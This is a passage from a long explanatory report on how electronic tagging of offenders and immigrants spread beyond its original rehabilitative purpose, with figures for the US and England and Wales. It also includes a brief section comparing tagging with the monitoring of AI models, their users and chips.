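# How electronic tagging spread beyond its first purpose, and what that implies for AI monitoring

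## What is electronic tagging, and what counts as its spread?

Electronic monitoring means checking a person's location or conduct remotely, through a fitted device or a phone app. Tagging is the form in which the person wears the device, usually on the ankle. In England and Wales, courts order tags for people on bail and as part of some sentences, prisons order them for people leaving custody, and the Home Office, the interior ministry, orders them for people on immigration bail. According to *GPS Monitoring Practices in Community Supervision* (2016), the engineers and researchers who built the first devices in the 1960s wanted to give young offender volunteers feedback that would help their rehabilitation. The change from that purpose to present uses is relevant to a newer debate about the systems that monitor AI models and the people who use them.

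### From order to sanction

A tag is one part of a procedure that begins with an order and may end in prison. It does not physically keep anyone at home. In England and Wales, several organisations share the work.

First, an authority imposes a condition. A court does this for defendants on bail and people serving community sentences, the governor or the Parole Board for people leaving prison, and the Home Office in immigration cases. The condition is a rule about conduct, such as being at home from 7pm to 7am, keeping out of a certain street or not drinking. *How Location Monitoring Works*, from U.S. Courts, describes the levels of home restriction that US federal courts use. A curfew covers fixed hours of the day. Home detention covers all hours except for approved absences such as work, school or worship. Home incarceration allows absences only for medical needs, court appearances and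 anything else the court specifically permits. A judge can also order a device without any home restriction, so that officers can use it to enforce some other condition.

The outsourcing company Serco then visits the person and fits the device, which is supplied by a second company, Allied Universal Electronic Monitoring. Many visits fail because the person is out or refuses. The National Audit Office, in *Electronic monitoring* (2026), found that in 2025 Serco tagged only 45% of people within the standard number of attempts, which is two for an adult.

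The device sends data to a monitoring centre that Serco staffs around the clock. If the data do not fit the condition, because the wearer has gone out during curfew or damaged the strap, the system generates an alert.

Staff check the alert before anyone acts on it. Some alerts have innocent causes. For example, satellite signals can bounce off buildings and make it look as if someone has left home when they haven't. The National Audit Office cites a review in which only 10–50% of alerts led to a breach notification. Serco counts breaches over a day that runs from 7am to 6.59 the next morning. It must notify officials by 10am that morning and send the supporting evidence by noon the following day, so the official responsible may wait between 29 and 53 hours after a breach for the details. Serco has to move faster only for a very small group of high-risk cases.

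Finally, an official decides what to do. The police deal with breaches of court bail, probation officers with breaches of sentences and release conditions, and the Home Office with immigration cases. They can talk to the wearer, change the conditions, give a formal warning, return the case to court or order the recall of someone released from prison. Nearly half of the notifications with a recorded outcome ended in "no further action", and the National Audit Office could not establish how many breaches lead to enforcement.

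US federal probation officers do most of this work themselves, from fitting devices to responding to alerts. According to *Federal Location Monitoring*, from U.S. Courts, each monitored person generates two or three alerts a month that need immediate investigation, and officers do not watch people's movements live around the clock.

A breach is a failure to keep a condition, whether or not the wearer has committed a crime. The UK government warns wearers in its guide *Electronic tags* that even a flat battery could count as a breach and put them back in court or in prison.

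That threat makes the device effective. The Sentencing Academy's *Electronic Monitoring* describes tagging as a way of shaping behaviour, in which people stay in, keep away from a place or stop drinking because they may face a sanction if they do not. Coercive control here means control of conduct backed by the threat of a sanction. The phrase can also refer to a pattern of domestic abuse, which is a separate subject.

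### What each device records

A radio-frequency tag shows only whether the wearer is at home during set hours. The tag sends out a constant radio signal, and a receiver in the home logs each time the signal comes into range or drops out of it. Once the wearer has left, officers cannot tell where that person went or how far, as U.S. Courts explains in *Use of Location Monitoring in the Field*. In one small exception, a wearer who passes another monitored address may be logged there, because a receiver will pick up any radio-frequency tag that comes close, as the Ministry of Justice notes in its *Code of Practice* (2024) for tagging data.

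A GPS tag records the wearer's location throughout the day. It finds its position from satellites, with help from mobile phone masts and wifi. The wearer has to charge it for at least an hour a day. Officers can mark zones on a map where the person must be at certain times, or must never go, and the system generates an alert when the person leaves a required zone or enters a forbidden one.

Ministry of Justice policy distinguishes collecting this trail from looking at it. If a GPS tag is used only to enforce an exclusion zone, staff may review the location data only for a lawful reason, such as a breach. But a court or prison can also impose what the ministry calls trail monitoring, which is meant to check the person's whereabouts. The supervising agency may then examine all the location data, so people wearing the same device can have very different amounts of privacy.

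An alcohol tag measures the alcohol in the wearer's sweat every 30 minutes. Once a day, at a set time, the wearer has to be within ten metres of a base station at home so that the tag can send its readings. The tag monitors conduct more than location, and the conduct it monitors, drinking, is legal for most adults.

Phone apps work by spot checks. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, uses an app called SmartLINK for people in immigration proceedings. At a scheduled check-in, the person takes a selfie, software compares it with photographs from enrolment, and the app may record a single GPS point, according to ICE's *What are Alternatives to Detention?*. If the faces do not seem to match, a member of staff looks at the pictures before anyone takes action. ICE says the app collects no location data between check-ins. ICE's *Tech and Privacy Questions*, written in about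 2023, adds that the phones the contractor gives to people without their own are technically capable of continuous tracking, but that ICE had chosen not to switch it on. A later official could reverse that decision without issuing any new equipment.

Apps can also collect information that an ankle tag can't. In an English pilot reported by the Law Gazette, people on licence (released from prison under conditions) record short videos of themselves and answer questions about their behaviour and recent activities. AI software confirms their identity, and a worrying answer triggers an alert to the probation service. The Ministry of Justice uses the face-matching tool in its probation check-in service only to confirm identity, and probation staff make the final decision.

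### Scope, population and intensity

Monitoring can spread in three directions, which need separate names because they do not always move together.

Scope means the purposes that monitoring serves. It grows when, for example, police use the location history from a tag fitted to enforce an exclusion zone to check whether the wearer was near an unrelated burglary. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Electronic monitoring* confirms that police can obtain location records for this kind of check.

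The population is the group of people being monitored. It grew in August 2023, when probation services in the East and West Midlands began tagging people released from prison who were at risk of committing domestic abuse.

Intensity is how closely the authorities monitor each person. If an official moves someone on a curfew from a radio-frequency tag to a GPS tag, the purpose and the person stay the same, but the record expands from the times that person came and went to everywhere they travelled. Intensity can also rise without a new device, if staff start to read data they used to leave unread.

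A rise in one direction may come with a fall in another. Of the people in ICE's monitoring programme in September 2024, fewer than 10% had a device on the body, and most had the app. An agency that enrols large numbers of people on an app monitors more people, but checks each of them less closely than it would with a GPS tag. Measuring the spread therefore requires looking at both the number of people monitored and the technology used.

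### Function creep and net-widening

Critics of tagging use two terms for spread they object to. The terms often appear together, but they describe different things, and showing that each has happened takes different evidence.

Function creep is the gradual use of a system for purposes other than the one for which people accepted it. The phrase was widely used for years before anyone examined it closely. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper function that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The change is transformative because the system ends up doing something different in kind, and imperceptible because each step looks like a minor extension of the last. Since nobody notices when the system becomes something else, nobody has the debate that a new system would have provoked. For Koops, calling a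 development function creep is a way to demand that debate belatedly.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, quotes Koops's definition and objects that it makes creep look like an exception. The essay argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so people should expect repurposing wherever someone holds data. If creep is normal, regulators need to set limits before anyone collects data, instead of watching for creep and correcting it as they could if it were an accident.

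GPS tags show why it is hard to say what counts as function creep. *Electronic monitoring using GPS tags*, a primer from the European digital rights network EDRi, lists uses of the data that go beyond checking bail conditions, including crime mapping, intelligence gathering and combination with camera and number-plate records. Much of this may be lawful. UK data protection law includes a form of purpose limitation, a rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another. But it lets authorities reuse data from one law enforcement purpose for another if the law authorises the new use and it is necessary and proportionate. Function creep can therefore be lawful. It happens imperceptibly, however, so a new kind of tagging order that a legislature openly debates and votes for doesn't count.

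Net-widening occurs when a measure meant to replace something harsher places people under more control than they would otherwise have faced. The idea goes back to the sociologist Stanley Cohen's essay *The Punitive City* (1979), which discussed halfway houses, community service and schemes to keep young people out of court. Reformers had promoted these as alternatives to institutions, but Cohen argued that they often became additions to them. He distinguished "thinning the mesh", in which people already in the system receive more intervention than before, from "widening the net", in which the system draws in people it would previously have left alone. Net-widening as defined here covers both.

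In Cohen's account of the mechanism, a police officer who stopped a teenager could once either let the matter drop or begin formal proceedings. A diversion scheme added a third option. It was intended for teenagers who would otherwise have gone to court, but officers could also use it for those they would otherwise have sent home. In a survey of eleven Californian projects that Cohen cites, only 51% of the young people were truly diverted, and the rest went through more official processing than they would have without the scheme. An English study of community service orders found that only about half of the offenders would otherwise have gone into custody. Cohen also thought that a kindly reputation made matters worse, since judges and police use a measure more readily when it seems benign.

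These figures come from the 1970s and from programmes without any electronics, and Cohen conceded that the proportions were difficult to estimate. Net-widening is inherently harder to show than function creep. Researchers can establish function creep largely from documents, by comparing what a system does now with what its sponsors first said it was for. To show net-widening, they have to know what would have happened to each person without the measure. A defendant on a tag might otherwise have been in a cell, in which case the tag has reduced the control over that person, or at home with no conditions, in which case it has increased it. The tag and its stated purpose are the same in both cases, so a rising number of tagged people is not in itself evidence of net-widening.

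### AI monitoring

AI monitoring means tracking what AI models do, what people do with them, or where the chips that run them are. Developers monitor models with software, often a second model, that reviews an AI system's actions or written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. Companies monitor users by scanning conversations for requests that break their rules, such as asking for help making a weapon. Chip monitoring mainly interests governments that restrict exports of advanced processors and want to check that a chip has not ended up in another country.

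Only the scanning of users targets people the way a tag does. But monitoring a model can also mean monitoring its users, because a log of what the model did for someone usually also shows what that person asked for.

The vocabulary of tagging fits AI monitoring fairly well. A company could take a scanner built to catch requests about biological weapons and use it to look for fraud, which would be a change of scope. It could also extend the scanner to customers it had previously exempted, or start keeping whole conversations instead of only the flagged ones. It is much less clear whether the way tagging spread tells us anything about where AI monitoring will go. A tagged person is under an official order, knows the device is there and faces sanctions set by law. Most people who type a question into a chatbot are not suspected of anything, and a monitored chip has no liberty to restrict.

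## What was tagging first meant to do, and how did it become a penalty?

Tagging began as an experiment in behavioural psychology. In the early 1960s Ralph and Robert Schwitzgebel, twin brothers studying at Harvard, built a radio system to track young offenders in the streets of Cambridge, Massachusetts. They wanted to know when a participant had gone to school or work so that they could reward him. The brothers shortened their surname to Gable in 1982 and published their later writing under that name.

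### Rewards for good conduct

The theory came from B.F. Skinner, who taught Robert at Harvard. Skinner worked mostly with pigeons. A pigeon that gets a food pellet each time it pecks a button will peck more, and one that gets a shock will stop. Skinner called this way of changing behaviour operant conditioning, and Ralph suggested trying it on juvenile delinquents. The twins preferred rewards to punishment. They later argued in *Electronic Monitoring: Positive Intervention Strategies* (2005) that punishment suppresses behaviour only while the threat lasts, just as a driver slows down for a police car and speeds up once it has gone.

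In an interview with Greg Beato for *The Lighter Side of Electronic Monitoring* (2012), Robert said the tracking equipment was needed to show when a teenager had arrived at work, so that he could be rewarded promptly.

Ralph built the system with an electronics engineer, William Hurd, partly from surplus missile-tracking gear. Each participant carried a battery pack and a transceiver, which sent and received radio signals. As he walked around, the transceiver activated relay stations in the neighbourhood that passed a location code to the laboratory, where a lighted map showed his position. The monitored area typically reached about five blocks from his home. Robert Gable (2011), in *Looking back*, recalls that a few participants also transmitted their heart rates. The surplus control panel had a button marked "Destroy", which the researchers had disabled. The youths loved to press it while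 the map showed someone moving.

Staff paid participants by the hour for tape-recorded interviews and gave bonuses, such as cash, food or sports tickets, to those who went to class, went to work or stayed sober. They varied the size and timing of the bonuses because the theory holds that people work harder for a reward they cannot predict. In the twins' most detailed example, which concerns punctuality, participants at first turned up for interviews as much as three hours early or late. One might get $5 for being only 45 minutes late, nothing for being five minutes early, and then a pair of baseball tickets for coming ten minutes late but giving a good interview. Another participant, a petrol station attendant, rode to work for several days in a donated limousine while the neighbours watched. Staff didn't need a tracker to reward punctuality at interviews, though, since they could see for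 themselves who had come in.

Ralph described a trial of continuous monitoring in *Issues in the Use of an Electronic Rehabilitation System with Chronic Recidivists* (1969). Its 16 participants ranged from an offender with more than a hundred arrests to a young businessman with no criminal record. Researchers monitored them using the tracking equipment, an adapted pager or an accompanying member of staff. Seven people continued for five days, four for ten days and two for more than 35 days, one of them for 167. Ralph concluded that most did not readily adapt. According to Robert, the equipment was heavy and embarrassing, and some people disliked carrying a "mobile conscience".

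This trial measured how long people would tolerate monitoring. Because participants received no incentives for taking part, it could not show whether rewards guided by a tracker changed anyone's behaviour. Ralph thought that cooperative people might stay on the system longer if researchers added incentives or the law required them to.

### The patent and the legal debate

The twins set out their research programme in 1964 in *A Program of Research in Behavioral Electronics*, written with Hurd and a fourth author. Ralph later cited that paper when he described medical versions of the system, which could locate a heart patient in an emergency or find someone who was lost and confused. He added that the same equipment, modified to record location frequently or continuously, might make it safe to release offenders who would otherwise stay in prison.

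He and Hurd had already designed such a system. They applied for a patent in June 1965 and received it, as No. 3,478,344, in November 1969. *Behavioral supervision system with wrist carried transceiver* describes a supervised area a mile square or larger, which might lie next to a prison. A central station calls each wearer's transceiver in turn and records where it is. The wearer also has a small coded transmitter on a wristband with an electrical circuit running through it. Cutting the band breaks the circuit and silences the transmitter, and the transceiver then sends an alarm. The station can automatically warn wearers who are about to break their conditions, and wearers can use a control on the transceiver to request a reward for something they have done.

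By 1965, therefore, most of the features that courts would later want in a tag had been described on paper but were not yet in use. Ralph wrote in 1969 that he had designed the security equipment but not built it, and that every wearer so far had been free to switch the device off or remove it.

In 1966 the *Harvard Law Review* published a note on the idea, *Anthropotelemetry: Dr. Schwitzgebel's Machine*. In a passage that Schwitzgebel quotes, the note argues that most parolees (people released from prison under supervision) pose no immediate danger to their neighbours, so officials should watch them less closely than prisoners. But it might be proper to track more intensively people whom prisons could not otherwise release safely. The note also suggests that courts might uphold tracking that produced information reasonably related to rehabilitation, because a parole officer needs to know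 a great deal about someone to help them. On that reasoning, officials could collect more data for rehabilitation than they could justify for safety alone.

Ralph wanted tighter limits. He would have allowed the system only for repeat offenders on parole, not for people on probation, who are supervised in the community and may not have gone to prison. Officers would collect only data related to the original offence, so a person convicted of a driving offence might have his speed monitored but not his location. They would overlook occasional minor lapses, and anyone who found the system too burdensome could return to prison without extra penalty. Ralph also wanted proof of long-term therapeutic benefit before anyone used the system.

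He wrote that officials might abuse it by using it merely for surveillance, or by extending it to suspected gang members, Communist Party members or government employees. Ten years before Cohen's essay, he also described a form of net-widening, in which officials might lock people up for minor violations in order to release them under monitoring.

In *Commentary* (1969), a response printed alongside Ralph's article, Bernard Beck of Northwestern University agreed that offenders would prefer the device to prison, but doubted that the safeguards would survive. He argued that the skills needed to build such a system were not rare, so anyone with money and power could make one without the protections. Beck also distrusted the evidence of small trials, in which hand-picked staff work with participants who know they are being watched. Once monitoring became routine, overworked and badly paid staff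 would run it. He asked what confidence anyone could have that officials would apply the humane conditions, and Ralph answered, "None." As a remedy, Ralph proposed making therapeutic effectiveness a continuing requirement, with periodic reviews like those for a broadcasting licence.

Nobody set up such a system, and the research got little support. The journal *Federal Probation* rejected an early manuscript from Ralph with a note saying it did not want such material in its office. When Robert wrote about a belt that exchanged vibrating signals with its wearer, *Psychology Today* headlined the article "Belt from Big Brother". The legal scholar Laurence Tribe, whom Gable cites, wrote in 1973 that Ralph had spent years seeking money to study how monitoring could be abused, and that almost every organisation he approached had turned him down.

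### Judge Love's anklet

By the time tagging returned, American penal policy had changed. *Electronic Monitoring and Correctional Policy* (National Institute of Justice, 1987) reports that a treatment philosophy guided the search for alternatives to prison in the 1960s. In the 1970s crime rose, the public lost patience with treatment, and legislatures passed laws to imprison more people for longer. The federal and state prison population more than doubled between 1972 and 1982, and courts in 39 states ordered solutions to overcrowding. A new cell cost between $25,000 and $75,000.

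Jack Love, a state judge in Albuquerque, New Mexico, was looking for a way to relieve crowded jails. In 1977 he had seen a newspaper comic strip in which a villain tracks Spider-Man with a device locked to his wrist. Love thought a similar device could let people convicted of minor offenses serve their sentences in a less degrading way than in prison. Several electronics companies, including Honeywell, turned him down, but Michael Goss, a Honeywell salesman, liked the idea. In 1982 Goss left to found National Incarceration Monitoring and Control Services.

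The company made a waterproof anklet about the size of a cigarette packet. It was essentially a modern radio-frequency tag. It had a range of about 150 feet, and its receiver reported to a central computer over the wearer's home telephone line.

The first wearer, in April 1983, was a man on probation who had been caught with heroin. He could leave home on weekdays to go to work. Ralph had argued that people on probation should never be put on such a system, but they were the first group a court used it on. Love's experiment involved three people according to Robert, and five according to the twins' 2005 article. Goss's company soon ran out of money. BI, a firm that made electronic identification tags for dairy cows, bought it and, according to Beato, became the industry's leading company.

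Other courts adopted home tags within a few years. Ford and Schmidt (1985), in *Electronically Monitored Home Confinement*, report that Palm Beach County, Florida, used them mainly for drunk drivers who would otherwise have been in jail. In 1986 San Diego County began a programme for "low-risk" offenders. The Los Angeles Times, in *Watchful Sensor Gives Convicted Offenders 150 Feet of Freedom*, described how someone with a 30-day sentence would serve it at home and at work, with an electronic sensor in place of a guard. The tag was used to enforce a sentence of confinement. These programmes were still tiny. When the National Institute of Justice surveyed ten of them, most were monitoring between four and 20 people at a time.

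### What courts kept and what they dropped

The home tag dropped the Harvard system's rewards and its signals between staff and wearer, and kept only a reduced form of location reporting. The Harvard system followed a person through several blocks of a city, whereas Goss's anklet showed only whether the wearer was near his telephone. The institute's 1987 report compares the features of equipment from ten manufacturers, including violation reports, curfew schedules and tamper detection. It lists no feature for rewarding wearers or sending them encouragement. One of the ten manufacturers was Ralph's own organisation in California. He also tried having participants encourage one another through a computer bulletin board, but the scheme did not spread.

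Courts probably had little use for the missing parts because a judge who orders someone to stay at home needs to know only whether that person is there, which a simple presence signal can show. A reward scheme needs staff who know each wearer well enough to choose a fitting prize and the right moment to give it. That takes time and money, and it doesn't show whether a person is obeying a curfew. Contractors built what these customers would pay for. Rewards for people who were supposed to be undergoing punishment were also hard to defend in public. Robert told Beato that people had accused him of "giving cookies to gang members".

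The reward-based method that the courts discarded was unproven, however. Gable himself thinks the original experiment failed partly because the technology was premature and partly because the experiment relied almost entirely on rewards. He writes that lasting reductions in crime among moderate-risk offenders require both incentives and some threat of sanctions.

### Was the first system benign?

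The experiments were benign in important respects, because participants volunteered, earned money and could leave without legal consequences. A participant might win baseball tickets because of a location report, but could not be jailed for one.

Yet many of the participants were already under legal supervision. Robert recalls that the youths liked coming to the project's first office, in a church basement, because probation officers would never look for them there. According to the National Institute of Justice, the people researchers tracked between 1964 and 1970 included parolees and mental patients. Consent standards were also loose. Robert has joked that young offenders made perfect research subjects because, like Skinner's pigeons, they were cheap and required no permission forms.

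The word "benign" fits the twins' experiments better than their plans, which went much further. Ralph imagined that if a parolee seemed to be in a high-crime area at two in the morning, a parole officer could send a signal reminding him to go home. *Sociotechnical design factors in remote instrumentation with humans in natural environments* (1970), a guide to designing such equipment by Robert Schwitzgebel and Bird, advised that units for parolees or psychiatric patients might need to be permanently attached and hard for the wearer to reach.

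Controlling offenders outside prison was part of the design from at least 1965, and in that sense the later penalty grew out of an existing aim. But the consequence of a location report changed. At Harvard, reports went to researchers who could give a reward, while in Albuquerque they went to a court that could send the wearer to jail. That is a real change of purpose, but it is a poor example of function creep as Koops defines it, because Love and Goss built a separate device rather than gradually converting the Harvard system, and Love announced its purpose openly.

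Ralph and Love made the same argument for monitoring, that it leaves a person freer than prison does. The argument applies only to people who would otherwise be in prison.

The twins came to regard what followed as a mistake. In their 2005 article, they complained that monitoring had moved into programmes that were based on sanctions and had doubtful long-term value. Robert wrote in 2011 that he did not regret the "naive enthusiasm" of the early work, but did regret that so much tagging had "turned homes into prisons". In the 2018 Wisconsin Watch article *Electronic monitoring pioneer wants less punishment, more reward*, he said monitoring would be a success when offenders wanted to stay on the system. His own system had not met that standard either, since about half of the participants handed the equipment back after five days.

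## How many people are tagged in criminal justice, and which groups were added?

The American tagging programmes of the mid-1980s were tiny, but by 2021 US criminal justice agencies were monitoring about 150,700 people. England and Wales began tagging in 1999 and had about 24,300 people on tags in criminal cases by March 2026. The numbers have clearly grown, but estimates of how fast vary widely because the counts differ in method and in which groups they include.

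### The American counts

The US government regularly surveys prisons, jails, probation and parole, but it has no equivalent survey for electronic monitoring and does not require agencies to report how many people they monitor. As a result, two estimates for 2009 differ widely. One put the number of GPS units in use at more than 90,000, while the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics put it at about 25,000. The bureau left out defendants awaiting trial and relied on voluntary reports, which many agencies did not submit. The higher estimate came without a detailed method and may have included devices that nobody was wearing.

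*Use of Electronic Offender Tracking Devices Expands Sharply* (2016), by the Pew Charitable Trusts, a non-profit research organisation, instead draws on a survey of the 11 companies known to make, sell or operate tags in the country. The seven that replied held an estimated 96% of the market. Each reported how many devices were active on 31 October of every year from 2005 to 2015, because counting on a single day avoids double-counting anyone tagged twice in a year. The companies knew nothing about the wearers, so Pew treated each device as one person.

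The number of people on tags rose from about 53,000 in 2005 to more than 125,000 in 2015, or roughly 131,000 allowing for companies that did not reply. GPS tags accounted for all the growth, rising from 2,900 to 88,000 while radio-frequency tags declined. People on tags in 2015 made up less than 2% of those in prison, in jail, on probation or on parole.

The Pew Charitable Trusts excluded immigration cases, which are generally civil matters. One of the companies also worked for ICE, so Pew sent it a separate form with instructions to leave that work out. The 2005 and 2015 figures therefore cover only criminal justice.

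The next national count came from the Vera Institute of Justice, a research group that campaigns against mass imprisonment. For *People on Electronic Monitoring*, Zhang, Kang-Brown and Kotler (2024) collected figures from federal agencies and from agencies in all 50 states and more than 500 counties. They found 254,700 adults on electronic monitoring in 2021, of whom 150,700 were in the criminal justice system and 103,900 were under ICE. Their total includes phone apps and alcohol monitors, which Pew had not counted, so it is not strictly a count of location tags. Virginia's prison and probation department alone had nearly 5,000 people on a check-in app in 2020, up from two people in 2018. It used the app for those it considered least dangerous.

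The growth rate depends on which of these figures one divides by which:

| Comparison | Arithmetic | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Pew 2005 to Pew 2015, criminal justice | 125,000 ÷ 53,000 = 2.36 | 136% in ten years |
| Vera 2015 to Vera 2021, criminal justice | 150,700 ÷ 109,100 = 1.38 | 38% in six years |
| Pew 2015 to Vera 2021, criminal justice | 150,700 ÷ 125,000 = 1.21 | 21% in six years |
| Pew 2015, criminal justice, to Vera 2021, all cases | 254,700 ÷ 125,000 = 2.04 | 104% in six years |

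The 104% figure is wrong because it compares a total that includes immigration with one that leaves it out. Zhang and colleagues avoid this error by adding 1,339 immigration cases to the 2005 figure. They find that monitoring across criminal justice and immigration grew nearly fivefold between 2005 and 2021, from 54,300 to 254,700 (4.7 times). In criminal justice alone, the number nearly tripled, from 53,000 to 150,700, though those two figures come from different methods.

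Vera's figure for criminal justice in 2015 is 109,100, well below Pew's 125,000, even though Vera counted more kinds of technology. Agencies may know less than manufacturers about how many people are tagged. In some places officials tell defendants to find a private monitoring company themselves, and some counties sent Vera no data. Comparing Pew's 2015 figure with Vera's 2021 figure therefore understates the growth over that period, and 38% is the better estimate.

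Most of that increase came after June 2019. The number rose by 13% in the four years to that date and by 23% in the next two. Local officials told Zhang and colleagues that during the pandemic, judges monitored more people awaiting trial because hearings were delayed, and courts kept fewer people in jail because of health orders. The increase also varied by place. In Los Angeles, the number of people monitored before trial rose from 24 in 2015 to 1,284 in 2021. New York City set up a pretrial programme in 2020 and monitored five people in two years.

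### The English and Welsh counts

In England and Wales, the National Audit Office reports that 13,400 people were on tags in January 2021 and 28,700 in March 2026. That would be growth of 114%, but the office warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

The definition of a tagged person changed between these counts. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Technical note* (2026), statisticians used to count someone as tagged if the contractor had assigned any equipment to at least one of that person's orders. Since June 2025 they have also required a successful visit, a confirmed installation and a device set up to check at least one condition. This stricter test should, on its own, have lowered the count.

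Serco also replaced Capita as the contractor in May 2024, and for more than a year it ran old and new computer systems side by side. Some people appeared in both systems and some in only one, with no shared identifier to match their records. The ministry suspended its statistics for a year.

It is safer to measure growth separately under each definition. Under the old one, the number of people tagged rose 56% in about three and a half years, from 13,400 in January 2021 to 20,893 in June 2024, the last count in the Ministry of Justice's *Electronic Monitoring Statistics Publication, England and Wales* (2024). Under the new one, it rose 12% in nine months, from 25,533 in June 2025 to 28,687 in March 2026. Nobody knows how much of the increase of 4,640 between June 2024 and June 2025 was real growth rather than an effect of the new definition.

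The official total then fell to 27,847 in June 2026 because officials had cleaned up the database, according to Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders* (2026). They closed orders that had expired but still showed as active, and removed expired cases in which the device had sent no signal for more than 14 days. The March total therefore included some people whose monitoring had ended. Comparing June 2026 with June 2025 probably understates the growth, because only the June 2026 figure was cleaned.

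The latest figure in the Ministry of Justice's *Electronic monitoring caseload* is 27,496, for 30 September 2026.

The National Audit Office divides the March 2026 total into five groups. The numbers behind its percentages come from the Ministry of Justice's *Electronic Monitoring Statistics Publication, England and Wales* (2026):

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Released from prison | 10,601 | 37% |
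| On court bail | 9,674 | 34% |
| On immigration bail | 4,392 | 15% |
| Serving a court sentence in the community | 3,922 | 14% |
| High-risk "specials", such as terrorism cases | 98 | under 0.5% |

Unlike Pew's figures, this total includes immigration cases. Without them, it is about 24,300 people. A third of the full total were on court bail, so they had not been convicted of the offence they were tagged for. People serving a community sentence were a much smaller group.

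### Who was added, and why

The government planned much of this growth. In September 2021 ministers promised to raise the number of people on tags from about 13,500 to 25,000 by 2025. HM Prison and Probation Service, the agency responsible for tagging, planned to do this largely by putting GPS and alcohol tags on prison leavers. Officials announced each new group and gave a reason for adding it, so most of this history is growth in the tagged population rather than function creep in Koops's sense.

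The radio-frequency tags of 1999 were used only to check that people kept to a curfew. Some wearers had received the curfew as a sentence. Others had left prison early on home detention curfew, a scheme that lets selected prisoners serve the last part of their time at home. In June 2024 the government doubled the maximum period on the scheme from about six months to a year because prisons were short of space, and prisons released 17,482 people under it by October 2025.

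Courts also tag defendants awaiting trial. Until 2026 they could do so only as an alternative to holding the defendant in prison. By June 2024 these defendants were the largest tagged group, at 7,411 people.

Courts next gained the power to order alcohol tags, in Wales from October 2020 and in England from the end of March 2021, as part of a new sentence that bans drinking for up to 120 days. The ministry limited the sentence to adults whose crimes were linked to alcohol, and excluded those dependent on alcohol unless they were also getting treatment. Within 15 months of the English launch, officials had extended alcohol tags to prison leavers across both countries. Their release conditions can require them to abstain completely or to follow a probation officer's instructions, such as a limit on drinking.

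In April 2021, days after alcohol tags launched in England, the government began a pilot for people convicted of burglary, theft or robbery. Anyone who met the criteria had to wear a GPS tag on release. Police compare the wearers' movements with the locations of recorded crimes, so the tag is used to investigate new offences as well as to supervise the wearer. No earlier group had been added to help investigate new offences. According to the National Audit Office, an official evaluation estimated that the scheme had prevented 16,000 unnecessary arrests, because police could use the location records to rule suspects out.

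At first this pilot covered people with prison sentences of at least 12 months. Soon afterwards, in October 2022, the Ministry of Justice lowered the minimum to 90 days, which brought in much less serious offenders. The scheme was still small in March 2026, with 702 people in 19 of the 43 police areas, but the government plans to extend it to the remaining areas.

In between, the Home Office had begun GPS tagging people on immigration bail, and a small pilot in 2022 had let probation officers add a tag to the conditions of people who had left prison without one.

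The August 2023 domestic abuse scheme tags prison leavers selected by risk, with the stated aim of protecting victims. Officials must judge each tag necessary and proportionate. Since July 2025, courts have also been able to include tagging in domestic abuse protection orders, which they may impose on alleged as well as proven perpetrators.

The reasons for tagging have multiplied along with the groups tagged. According to the foreword to the Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates' *Electronic monitoring in practice* (October 2026), tagging is now expected to serve aims including public protection, victim safety, rehabilitation and compliance, and officials increasingly rely on it because prisons are overcrowded.

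### The Sentencing Act 2026

The largest planned expansion is a response to prison overcrowding. Parliament passed the Sentencing Act in January 2026 to move more offenders from prison to supervision in the community. The Ministry of Justice had estimated in September 2025 that this could mean up to 22,000 more people tagged each year from 2027. About 13,000 would be prison leavers, 8,000 people on court bail and 1,000 people serving community orders. The National Audit Office found in June 2026 that the ministry's early revised estimates were broadly similar, though very uncertain.

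A new release system for prisoners was due to start in September 2026. Many people will leave prison after a third of their sentence, unless they have behaved badly, and wear a tag until 40% of the sentence has passed. Those convicted of more serious violent or sexual offences will leave halfway through and wear one until 67% has passed. Tagging becomes the default on release, but probation staff can exempt people for whom it is unsuitable, such as those who are homeless, and the default doesn't apply to anyone who would wear the tag for less than 30 days.

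Under these rules, most tagging periods are short. The gap between a third and 40% is about 6.7% of the sentence, so someone serving three years would wear a tag for about two and a half months. Someone serving less than about 15 months would fall below the 30-day minimum, so the default would not cover them. Someone released halfway through a six-year sentence would wear a tag for about a year.

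The figure of 22,000 is also a yearly total, so it cannot be added to the 27,496 people wearing tags on a single day. If 13,000 extra prison leavers each wore a tag for two and a half months, the daily count would rise by about 2,700. The work of fitting and removing tags would grow much faster than the count. By 30 September 2026 there was no sign of a surge, and the number of prison leavers on tags had fallen by about 500 in a month.

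The Act removed the rule that a court could tag a defendant only to avoid remanding them. Since the change took effect in March 2026, a judge can tag someone who would otherwise have gone home without a tag.

### Orders without tags

The rules have grown faster than the system that carries them out. In March 2026 about 8,900 people had an active tagging order but no tag on record, which was 24% of everyone who was supposed to be wearing one. The prison and probation service was still working out how many of these cases were real. Some were orders that staff should have closed, for instance because the person had gone back to prison. But the 8,900 also left out people whose tags had been disconnected for two weeks or more, because the official count still treated them as tagged. The true number of unmonitored people could therefore have been lower or higher.

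Many tags also go on late. Inspectors examined 180 cases for the October 2026 inspection and judged that only 55% of GPS and radio-frequency tags had been fitted promptly, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Inspectors Find Electronic Tags Were Often Installed Late*. About one person in five waited more than two weeks. In nearly one case in ten, the contractor had still not assigned any equipment as late as five months after monitoring should have begun. Missed appointments and mistakes in setting up the monitoring were among the causes. People waiting for a tag may have to stay at home for long periods.

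Serco can meet its contract target while leaving many people untagged, because the target is based on visits rather than fitted tags. In February 2026 the company met it by making two timely attempts in 95% of adult cases, but tagged only 62% of the people it visited. The National Audit Office also found errors in about 21% of the orders sent to Serco through a new system that was meant to reduce mistakes.

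Enforcement is also under strain. The commissioner of London's Metropolitan Police says the force deals with over 100 tag breaches a day. It has begun a pilot, due to run until spring 2027, in which officers will not act on a curfew breach or a flat battery lasting less than an hour unless the wearer poses a particular risk. The pilot covers people on court bail, according to a Sky News story carried in Black Country Radio's *Police to reduce enforcement of minor tag breaches*. Officers still review every notification, but the force expects the number needing police action to fall by more than 15%.

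Police had already complained to the National Audit Office that courts often responded to a bail breach by imposing the same conditions again. The auditors could not check this, because officials don't routinely analyse those outcomes. The ministry expects the Act to add about 4,200 bail breaches a year that end in custody, and police forces have received no extra money to deal with them.

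## How did tagging reach immigrants who are not serving a sentence?

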